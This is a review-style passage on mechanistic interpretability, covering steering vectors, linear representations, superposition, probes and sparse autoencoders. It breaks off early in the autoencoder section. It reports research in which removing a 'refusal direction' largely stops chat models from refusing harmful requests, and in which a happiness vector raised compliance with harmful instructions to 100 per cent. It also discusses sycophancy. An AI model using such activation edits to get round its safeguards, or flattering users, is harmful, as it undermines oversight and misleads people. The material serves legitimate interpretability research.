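# From Steering Vectors to Features: What Sparse Autoencoders Are Meant to Add to the Study of Language Models

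## Activations, directions and features inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. One of its tools is the steering vector, a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs to change how it behaves. For example, adding a steering vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them to excess, makes the model agree with its users more often. The researcher can see this effect without knowing what the vector adds, which may be flattery, deference, a tendency to say "yes", or some mixture of these.

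The word "sycophancy" can refer to several different traits. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which develops a psychological measure of sycophancy, starts from nine candidate facets, including agreement, deference to authority and obsequiousness. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a language model graded 175 responses, spanning seven levels of sycophancy, on seven attributes from 0 to 4. Scores for overt flattery rose from 0 to 4 across the levels, while scores for conformity to the user's beliefs changed by only 1.36 points. A vector extracted from the two ends of such a dataset would probably represent flattery much more than conformity, even if it were labeled "sycophancy".

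Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, used a vector of this kind to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model from Meta, agree less. The test presented the model with both sides of each topic. For example, one user thinks cats are better than dogs and another thinks the reverse, and a model that agrees with both is pleasing the user. Before steering, the model agreed with such statements 93 per cent of the time, and the vector cut that agreement by 89 per cent. But the vector also made the model less likely to agree with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. That agreement fell by 14 or 20 per cent, depending on which of the paper's two figures is used. So the vector partly represented agreement in general. It can't have pushed the model equally towards "no" on every statement, because agreement with true statements fell much less.

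Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, got a cleaner separation in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, another open-weight model. They sorted their examples by whether the user's claim was true, and obtained separate vectors for sycophantic agreement (echoing a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5), genuine agreement and praise. Each vector changed its own behaviour and had little effect on the others. Buchan's vector came from contrasting agreement with disagreement, whether or not the user's claim was true, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Buchan's vector and the one for sycophantic agreement could still both be called a "sycophancy vector", and it took an experiment designed for the purpose to tell them apart.

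### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3-8B). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B), each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), the vector for "plays" can come to reflect an earlier "Jordan". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

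Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

vector after layer 8 = vector after layer 7 + attention output of layer 8 + MLP output of layer 8

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream at any layer as the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. This description leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the sum without changing the basic idea much. At the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

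In a simplified example with three numbers instead of 4,096, a token might enter as (1, 0, 2). Attention adds (0, 1, −1), which gives (1, 1, 1), and the MLP adds (2, 0, 0), which gives (3, 1, 1). This last list is an activation, which is the set of numbers a model holds at one layer and one token position. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activation or change it partway through a run, as steering does. Because later layers work from the same running total, a vector added at layer 8 can affect every computation after it.

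However, many different sets of vectors add up to (3, 1, 1), so we cannot tell from the sum alone which ones were added. Similarly, if an activation combines a topic, a tone and an opinion of the user, we cannot tell from its 4,096 entries alone which part represents which.

### Concepts as directions

A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in this space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes its two core claims, that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the length of a concept's vector corresponds to the concept's intensity. If the hypothesis is correct, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions. A feature here means a unit of meaning that the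 model represents internally, usually as a direction.

To measure how far an activation extends along a direction, researchers take the dot product, multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. For example, if the activation is (2, 1, −1) and the direction for agreement is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0. Steering by adding three times the agreement direction changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4, −1) and raises the dot product to 5.0.

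Suppose the same model also has a direction for praise, (0.6, 0, 0.8). The original activation scores 0.4 on it and the steered one scores 1.48, although the steering was not meant to add praise. The score rises because the two directions are not at right angles, so a push along one is also a partial push along the other. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of meaningful directions, and a single steering vector can unintentionally change the scores on many of them.

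Several kinds of evidence support the idea that concepts are represented as directions. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) traces the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which "men" minus "women" came out close to "king" minus "queen", as though the difference in gender were a single fixed vector. Simple classifiers called probes can also read many properties from activations, often with little more than a dot product. Steering is a third kind of evidence. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical explanation. It analyses a simplified model of text and shows that predicting the next token, combined with the usual training algorithm's bias towards certain solutions, promotes linear representations. The paper also confirms some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2.

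The hypothesis has a weak version, that some concepts are directions, and a strong version, that all are. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have shown the strong version to be false for some models. Days of the week are a standard counterexample to the idea of one direction per concept. Models can arrange them in a circle, which requires two dimensions, so no single direction captures where Tuesday sits relative to Sunday.

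The phrase also covers more than one claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes the claims that adding a certain vector shifts a concept, that a dot product can read the concept off, and that whole activations are sums of features. A probe and a steering vector are both stored as lists of 4,096 numbers, but they respond differently when the coordinates of the space change, and success with one does not establish the other. A successful steering experiment with the sycophancy vector is therefore evidence that adding the vector changes the behaviour, but not about whether the vector stands for one concept or several.

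### Why not read the neurons?

Individual neurons are a more obvious place to look for concepts. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. Early interpretability researchers examined neurons one at a time, following the neuron doctrine from neuroscience, which treats the single cell as the functional unit of the nervous system. They soon found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things, which are called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the neuron must respond strongly to at least two distinct concepts and interfering with it must also change the model's behaviour on both.

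There is even less reason to expect individual entries of the residual stream to be meaningful than individual MLP neurons. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each number separately, which distinguishes its axes from other directions. Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream. One could rotate its coordinate system and adjust the weights to match without changing the computation, at least if one ignores normalisation, as Barez and colleagues do. A single entry of a steering vector therefore need not mean anything.

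The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, illustrates this with five features in a plane, whose arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1 and no other exceeds 0.31, so the active feature is easy to identify. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the arrow between them. The inactive feature there has a reading of 0.62, and the two active ones have readings of only 0.19. Superposition of this kind therefore works only when few features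 are active at a time.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, features crowd each other much less, because a huge number of directions can be nearly at right angles to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even if the next layer must read each of them linearly. This means there is room for superposition, but experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models use it.

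Researchers disagree about whether superposition occurs in real neural networks. Elhage and colleagues, who popularised the idea in 2022, observed it directly in toy networks they had trained, but wrote only of "the superposition we suspect might exist in real neural networks" (quoted in the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*). Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, consider the evidence for it ample. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis, not an established fact, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is true or merely useful. Other work in 2026 has challenged it by re-examining the neurons themselves.

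Much of the disagreement is about how strongly polysemantic neurons support superposition. Superposition would produce them, but they can also arise without it. For example, two features in a space of two neurons might lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so there is no superposition, but the first neuron still responds to both features because neither direction lines up with a single neuron. Barez and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can appear even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own.

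The slanted case is already enough reason to study directions instead of single neurons. Superposition adds the claim that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. Older techniques for finding structure in data, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so such a technique could in principle list all of the layer's features only if there were 4,096 or fewer. If the layer holds a hundred thousand features, the list must leave most of them out or blend them together, and researchers need a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions.

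### Two senses of "black box"

People often call language models black boxes, which can mean two things. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from functions that are proprietary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in the second sense, to describe access. It defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, and white-box access as full access to the system, including its weights and activations. Someone with white-box access can still face a black box in the first sense, because they can have every number in the model without being able to explain what the numbers do.

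Steering is white-box in the sense that it requires access to a model's activations. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use the term this way in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They steered models along vectors for protected attributes such as gender in simulated decisions about credit, college admission, criminal trials and medical diagnosis, and often found a substantial dependence on those attributes where tests on inputs and outputs had suggested little or none. But they extract the gender vector from text that contains both explicit markers, such as pronouns, and stereotyped traits and occupations, so that it captures both. If adding this vector changes a credit score, that shows the model is sensitive to the combination, but not which part of it caused the change.

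The same is true of the sycophancy vector. Buchan had the weights of Llama-3-8B, chose the layer, computed the vector and could have printed all 4,096 of its entries, but still had to infer what it contained from the model's behaviour. From here on, "black box" means a model whose internals can be inspected but remain unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to supply the missing description by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned list. A person should be able to examine and name each of these directions separately. Applied to the sycophancy vector, an SAE should show how much of the vector represents flattery, how much deference and how much agreement of any kind.

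## Finding a behavioural direction, and what it leaves unexplained

A behavioural direction is a direction in activation space along which a behaviour becomes more or less likely. Researchers usually find one by running a model on examples with and without the behaviour and subtracting one set of activations from the other. For sycophancy, they might write a few hundred questions in which a user gives an opinion and the model must choose between two answers, (A) and (B). Each question yields two prompts, one ending with the letter of the answer that agrees with the user and the other with the letter of the answer that does not. The two prompts form a contrastive pair because they differ mainly in whether they show the behaviour.

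### Difference in means

The researcher runs the model on every prompt and records the activation at one layer and one token position, such as layer 13 at the answer letter. The steering vector is the average difference within the pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ [a(positive prompt i) − a(negative prompt i)]

Here N is the number of pairs, a(…) is the recorded activation, and the sum runs over all the pairs. Researchers call the method difference in means.

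Suppose there are two pairs and the activations have only three entries. In the first pair the activations are (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), which differ by (3, 0, −2). In the second they are (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1), which differ by (1, 0, 0). The average of the two differences is (2, 0, −1). To steer the model, the researcher multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds it to the activations at the same layer while the model processes new text. With a coefficient of 2, an activation of (1, 1, 1) becomes (5, 1, −1). The researcher then measures the behaviour, either by comparing the model's probabilities for the two answers or by having people or another model grade its free-form replies.

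Pairing the prompts removes what the two prompts in each pair have in common. The second entry is 1 in one pair and 3 in the other, perhaps because it reflects the topic of the question, but it is the same within each pair and so cancels out. Subtracting the average of the negative activations, (1, 2, 1.5), from the average of the positive ones, (3, 2, 0.5), gives the same vector, (2, 0, −1), so the arithmetic doesn't need pairs. But if the positive and negative prompts come from different sources, any consistent difference between the sources ends up in the vector along with the behaviour.

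Researchers choose the layer, the position and the coefficient mostly by trial and error. They compute a vector at each layer, test them all, and keep the one that works best. The coefficient has to be large enough to have a visible effect but not so large that the text becomes incoherent.

### Early results, from weddings to refusal

A single pair of prompts can be enough to find a direction that steers a model. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another and adds the result to the model's activations on new text. They contrasted "weddings" with a blank prompt in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90 per cent of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent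 of the unsteered ones. Steering worked less well for other topics. When GPT-3.5 judged whether completions were about a target topic, steering raised the rate by 5 to 20 per cent for most topics and had no such effect for "art".

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also includes any incidental difference between them, such as length or tone. To average out such differences, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of multiple-choice pairs of the kind described above. They tested seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or modification. A typical corrigibility question was whether the model consented to its developers' wish for it to use more slang.

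Contrastive Activation Addition worked well for corrigibility. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer over 50 new questions was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. The sycophancy vector had much less effect. The corresponding probabilities of the sycophantic answer were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector made that answer, if anything, slightly less likely. The vector did work in both directions on free-form replies from the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated these replies for sycophancy, and the average rating rose from 0.58 to 1.26 when the vector was added and fell to 0.26 when it was subtracted, although all three ratings are low on a scale that runs to 10.

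Activations for answers with and without the behaviour started to form separate clusters about a third of the way through the model, and steering in the 7-billion-parameter model worked best at around layer 13 of 32. A vector from layer 13 also worked when Panickssery and colleagues added it at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply at around layer 17. They suggest that the model may already have used the relevant information by that layer.

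The best-known behavioural direction is the one for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each, they compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected one difference vector. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When they prevented a model from representing the direction, it largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

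The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so the vector could contain anything that distinguishes them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this. They use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and write that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safeguards) has stopped it from refusing. It also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, where Arditi and colleagues had reported one.

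### Probes and trained vectors

There are two other common ways to get a direction. One is to train a probe to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with a learned list of weights, adds a constant, and predicts that the text has the property if the total is above zero. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio (2017), who trained such classifiers separately from the network and used them to compare how much information was linearly readable at each layer.

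A probe's weights form a vector of the same size as an activation, so one can also steer with them. But the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose activations have two entries. They are (1 + n, n) on sycophantic text and (−1 + n, n) on other text, where n is an unrelated quantity that varies between texts. If n has the same average in both groups, the difference in means is (2, 0). A good probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels n and leaves 1 or −1. Its weights are (1, −1), where the −1 serves only to cancel n. Steering with (1, −1) therefore also changes the second entry, which contains no information about sycophancy.

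Something like this may explain a result in *Representation Engineering* (2023), which compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, in a Llama 2 chat model. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, gave the direction that classified scenarios most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing that direction barely changed what the model wrote. Difference in means did best overall across tests of reading, steering and removal.

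The other alternative is to train the steering vector itself. The researcher keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector's entries step by step until adding the vector makes the desired outputs likely. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared difference-in-means vectors for refusal with two kinds of trained vector, using cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, even though the vectors acted through largely the same parts of the model.

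Trained vectors can steer better than difference-in-means vectors, but they are harder to interpret. Training rewards any vector that produces the right output, even if the model's activations never move in that direction on ordinary text. A difference-in-means vector is at least computed from activations the model produced.

### What a probe can read and what a model uses

High accuracy shows that a probe can recover the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing, which stays in the residual stream although nothing later depends on it.

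*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that counted objects. These models process patches of an image in roughly the way that language models process tokens. In the last layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but those patches no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the object patches influenced the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

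Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap in a language model. They compared the weights of a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features first by how closely they aligned with the probe, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer for up to 27 per cent of statements. Removing features that only the probe weighted highly changed it for 6 per cent, and removing random features changed it for 1 per cent.

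The shared features' larger effect is unsurprising, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the difference shrank, to 12.2 per cent for the shared features against 8.5 per cent for those that only the probe relied on. These probe-only features still affected behaviour much more than random ones did. The small overlap is the more secure finding, and it means that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model relies on.

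A powerful enough probe can also mislead by learning the task from its own training examples instead of finding the answer in the activations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a check for this, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task, such as predicting arbitrary labels, and see how much better it does on the real one. A linear probe may also fail to find information that is there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that nonlinear probes have recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages.

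### What a working steering vector establishes

Steering avoids the main weakness of probes because it is an intervention. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more sycophantic, and adding random vectors of the same length does not, then something in the later layers responds to that vector in a way that affects sycophancy.

However, the behaviour may not depend on that direction in ordinary use. For example, a model might agree with the user whenever two entries of an activation add up to more than 3. On ordinary text, the first entry always stays near 0, and the second rises when the user sounds confident. Adding (4, 0) makes this model agree every time, so a researcher could reasonably report a vector for agreement. But on ordinary text the model agrees because of the second entry, which the vector doesn't change.

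Subtracting the vector can stop a behaviour without showing that the direction was responsible for it. For example, subtracting (4, 0) from an activation of (0, 5) gives (−4, 5), and the model stops agreeing even though the first entry was already zero. A better test is to remove only what the activation already contains along the direction, which in this example leaves the activation unchanged.

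The evidence on refusal is stronger than usual because Arditi and colleagues both added the direction and removed it, and each intervention changed how often the models refused. In one model, they also found that, without steering, activations extended much further along the direction for harmful instructions than for harmless ones. So the direction seems to play a part in ordinary refusals, but these results leave open what it represents.

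In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) described the mechanisms behind steering vectors as poorly understood. Cheng and colleagues wrote much the same in 2026, after the method had spread widely. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) treat these vectors as mixtures to be taken apart, and list applications to emotions, roles and personas such as "evil".

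### What averaging hides

Some of the difficulty comes from the averaging. Let A be a direction for flattery and B a direction for deference. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset differ by 2A, because the sycophantic answer only flatters the user, and the other half differ by 2B, because it only defers to the user's authority. The average is A + B. The average is the same if every sycophantic answer in the dataset both flatters and defers, so that each pair differs by A + B. Someone who has only the vector cannot tell which kind of dataset it came from.

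Averaging can also hide a component completely. If half the pairs differ by C and the other half by −C, C cancels out. Researchers use this deliberately when they randomise whether (A) or (B) is the sycophantic answer, so that the vector does not simply represent the letter A. But averaging can also cancel differences they would have wanted to know about. For example, if some sycophantic answers are warmer than their alternatives and others are colder, the average may contain no warmth component.

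The individual differences are more informative than their average. If A and B are at right angles and equally long, each pair's difference in the mixed dataset has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the final vector, compared with 1 in the uniform dataset. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this agreement for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had a larger effect and backfired less often when the individual differences lined up more closely with the average.

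Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable where a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, and suggests that many such representations are nonlinear. That may be right, but a mixture of several behaviours, each represented linearly, would produce the same scattered differences. If the problem is a mixture, splitting the vector into parts should help, whereas a nonlinear representation would need something other than fixed directions.

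### Steering that works on average

An average effect can hide failures, just as an average vector can. If a vector raises the score for the desired answer by 3 on each of two questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the third, the average effect is still an increase of 1.5.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect. They applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question, they measured how much higher the model scored the answer that shows the behaviour than the other answer, at seven steering coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The line slopes upwards when steering works, but in several datasets it sloped downwards for almost half of the questions.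 Braun and colleagues later found that steering had the opposite effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the intended behaviour. For corrigibility, the models were easier to steer when the corrigible answer was (B), while for a dataset on self-awareness they were easier to steer towards (A). Steering towards "Yes" also generally worked better than steering towards "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters and the words in the training pairs, so if their effects simply added to that of the behaviour, both should have cancelled out of the vector. Either that assumption is too simple, or the vector has no letter component but the model responds differently to the same vector depending on which letter it favours.

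*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies another source of variation. Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. If two activations start at 0 and 4 along the direction, adding 5 moves them to 5 and 9. The first may end up in the normal range and the second well above any value that occurs on ordinary text.

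Both models found roughly the same datasets easy or hard to steer. This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from the behaviours and how the datasets represent them, and less from peculiarities of either model. Tan and colleagues suggest several reasons why they could hardly steer some behaviours at all. The datasets may have been too small or of poor quality, or the models may not represent the behaviour linearly. What people call one behaviour may also correspond to several in the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate vectors for sycophantic agreement and praise make this last explanation plausible.

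### Many vectors for one behaviour

Even a steering vector that works on every question can be written as a sum of other vectors in many ways, just as an activation can. Because these sums all give the same vector, choosing between them requires evidence about which directions the model uses.

The vector is not unique either. Suppose the later layers ignore the second entry of the activation. Then (2, 0, −1) and (2, 7, −1) have exactly the same effect on the output, although their cosine similarity is only 0.30. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this into a general argument. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

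change in output = c × J × v

where c is the coefficient and J is a table of how strongly each output score responds to each entry of the activation. If there is a vector w for which J × w = 0, then v + w changes the output exactly as v does, and so does v plus any multiple of w. An unlimited number of vectors then have the same effect, and observing the output cannot single out one of them as the model's representation of sycophancy.

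The argument depends on such a w existing. A language model has many more output scores than activation entries, so nothing guarantees a direction that affects none of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite earlier work suggesting that large networks do have directions with little or no effect. They tested this on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two small models. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector made little difference. Replacing the steering vector with one obtained by a different statistical method also made little difference, even though the cosine similarities between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

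These experiments are less conclusive than the argument. The random vectors had length 1, so adding them hardly changed the steering vector if it was much longer. The two vectors with a similarity of −0.54 produced similar text, but vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects if either steers strongly. One possible reason is that neither vector had much effect.

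Vectors that clearly steer provide better evidence. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they performed about equally well.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found the same with refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that assume the model has a body. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The choice of direction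 mainly changed how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information or politely changing the subject.

One explanation is that the directions share a component. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but if the decision to refuse depends only on the first entry, they will produce equally many refusals. The other entries could then determine the style. But a shared component cannot fully explain refusal. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety-related direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the vague, unsupported or otherwise unanswerable requests. The refusal rate, the single number that steering changes, does not show this variety.

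### The happiness vector

*Representation Engineering* used more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, to find directions for six emotions in Llama-2-Chat-13B. Adding the happiness vector made the model's replies cheerful, but it also unexpectedly raised its compliance rate on 500 harmful instructions from 0 to 100 per cent. Adding the sadness vector left the rate at 0.

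There are at least three ways to explain this. The vector might contain a component for compliance, because people in happy scenarios tend to say yes. Or it might represent only happiness, and the later layers might have learned from human text that happy speakers are more obliging. *Representation Engineering* leans towards this explanation and cites psychological research in which people in a good mood comply more readily. Or the added vector might have been large enough to disrupt whatever normally produces a refusal, but then the sadness vector would have to be less disruptive for some reason.

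All three explanations predict cheerful compliance, so the steering result cannot distinguish between them. If the vector contains compliance as a separate part, a researcher could remove it and keep the happiness, but if the later layers connect the two, no improvement to the vector would separate them.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared two small models, one that readily complied with requests and one that did not, and found that the relations between their emotion vectors were very similar, with a correlation of 0.81. The way a model represents emotions therefore doesn't determine how compliant it is. This is some indirect evidence that any connection between happiness and compliance arises in later computations. Repeating the happiness experiment in these two models would be a more direct test, but the study did not do this.

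### When control is enough

One could argue that none of this matters much if the vector changes behaviour as intended. People used many medicines effectively before anyone knew how they worked, and steering vectors are much easier to test than medicines. Panickssery and colleagues computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and the steered models scored about as well as the unsteered ones on a broad test of knowledge.

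This reply is right for some purposes, such as when a developer wants a model to write fewer toxic sentences in response to a known kind of prompt. Turner and colleagues used Activation Addition to reduce the average toxicity of Meta's OPT model from 0.134 to 0.112, with some loss of fluency. That result holds whether the vector represented kindness, formality or an aversion to certain words. The developer can measure toxicity and fluency directly and decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile. It also doesn't matter that many other vectors would have worked equally well, because the developer needs only one.

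The same goes for a probe used as an alarm. If it reliably distinguishes deceptive replies from honest ones on the texts a company sees, it is useful even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. The company only needs the probe's output to stay correlated with deception, and it can keep checking that it does.

Steering vectors are less reliable when conditions change. Tan and colleagues extracted vectors under one set of instructions and applied them under others. Most still worked reasonably well, but they were less effective on average, and for some behaviours they failed. Transfer was best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This limits the usefulness of steering, because people often use it to make a model behave in ways it normally doesn't. A developer who doesn't know what a vector contains has little basis for predicting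 which new prompts it will fail on, and must test them one by one.

Being able to control sycophancy with a steering vector also does not explain why a model is sycophantic. A company that wants to correct the training process needs to know whether that process rewarded flattery, deference or agreement of any kind, but the same vector might affect all three. Similarly, a successful steering experiment does not establish an auditor's claim that a model represents honesty internally.

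Side effects are the hardest case, because testing finds only those that someone thought to test for. A researcher who graded the happiness vector only on tone would have recorded a complete success and missed its effect on compliance. To anticipate that effect, the researcher would have needed to compare the vector with a list of other things the model represents, which contrastive pairs for happiness do not provide.

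## Training a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature, with a direction that is fixed after training and a strength that varies from token to token. An SAE for a layer with 4,096 dimensions might have 65,536 features, with 50 active on any one token.

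### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Most SAEs use some variation of the equations that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) set out in *Towards Monosemanticity*:

strengths: f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Df + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here x is the activation, f is the list of m strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights in E and D and the constants in b and c to minimize the average loss over many activations.

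Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one SAE feature. Multiplying D by f scales each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results. The decoder then adds the same vector c to every reconstruction. Because c starts out near the middle of the training activations, the SAE features only have to account for how an activation differs from a typical one. The encoder subtracts c first for the same reason.

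Each row of the encoder matrix E belongs to one SAE feature. The encoder takes the dot product of this row with the activation, adds the feature's entry in b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the entry in b is −0.3, the feature stays off until the dot product exceeds 0.3. Each row therefore works much like a linear probe, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. They take a feature's direction from the decoder, not the encoder, because a good detector can include weights unrelated to what it detects. In the earlier example, the −1 in the probe (1, −1) only cancelled an unrelated quantity.

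The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 norm. Without the penalty, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be useless. For example, it could have 8,192 features, two for each of the 4,096 axes, pointing in opposite directions. Then 4,096 features would be active on almost every token, and their strengths would just be the sizes of the activation's original entries.

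Bricken and colleagues also keep every column of D at length 1. Otherwise, training could halve all the strengths and double all the columns, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or turning any features off. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later recipe that lets the lengths vary but multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its column, so this rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

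Neither term of the loss depends on what the language model does with the activation afterwards, so an SAE could learn patterns in the text that the model never uses. For the same reason, if changing an SAE feature has a sensible effect on the model's output, this is independent evidence for the feature, because the SAE was not trained to produce such effects.

### Three features in two dimensions

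Suppose a model represents three features as directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

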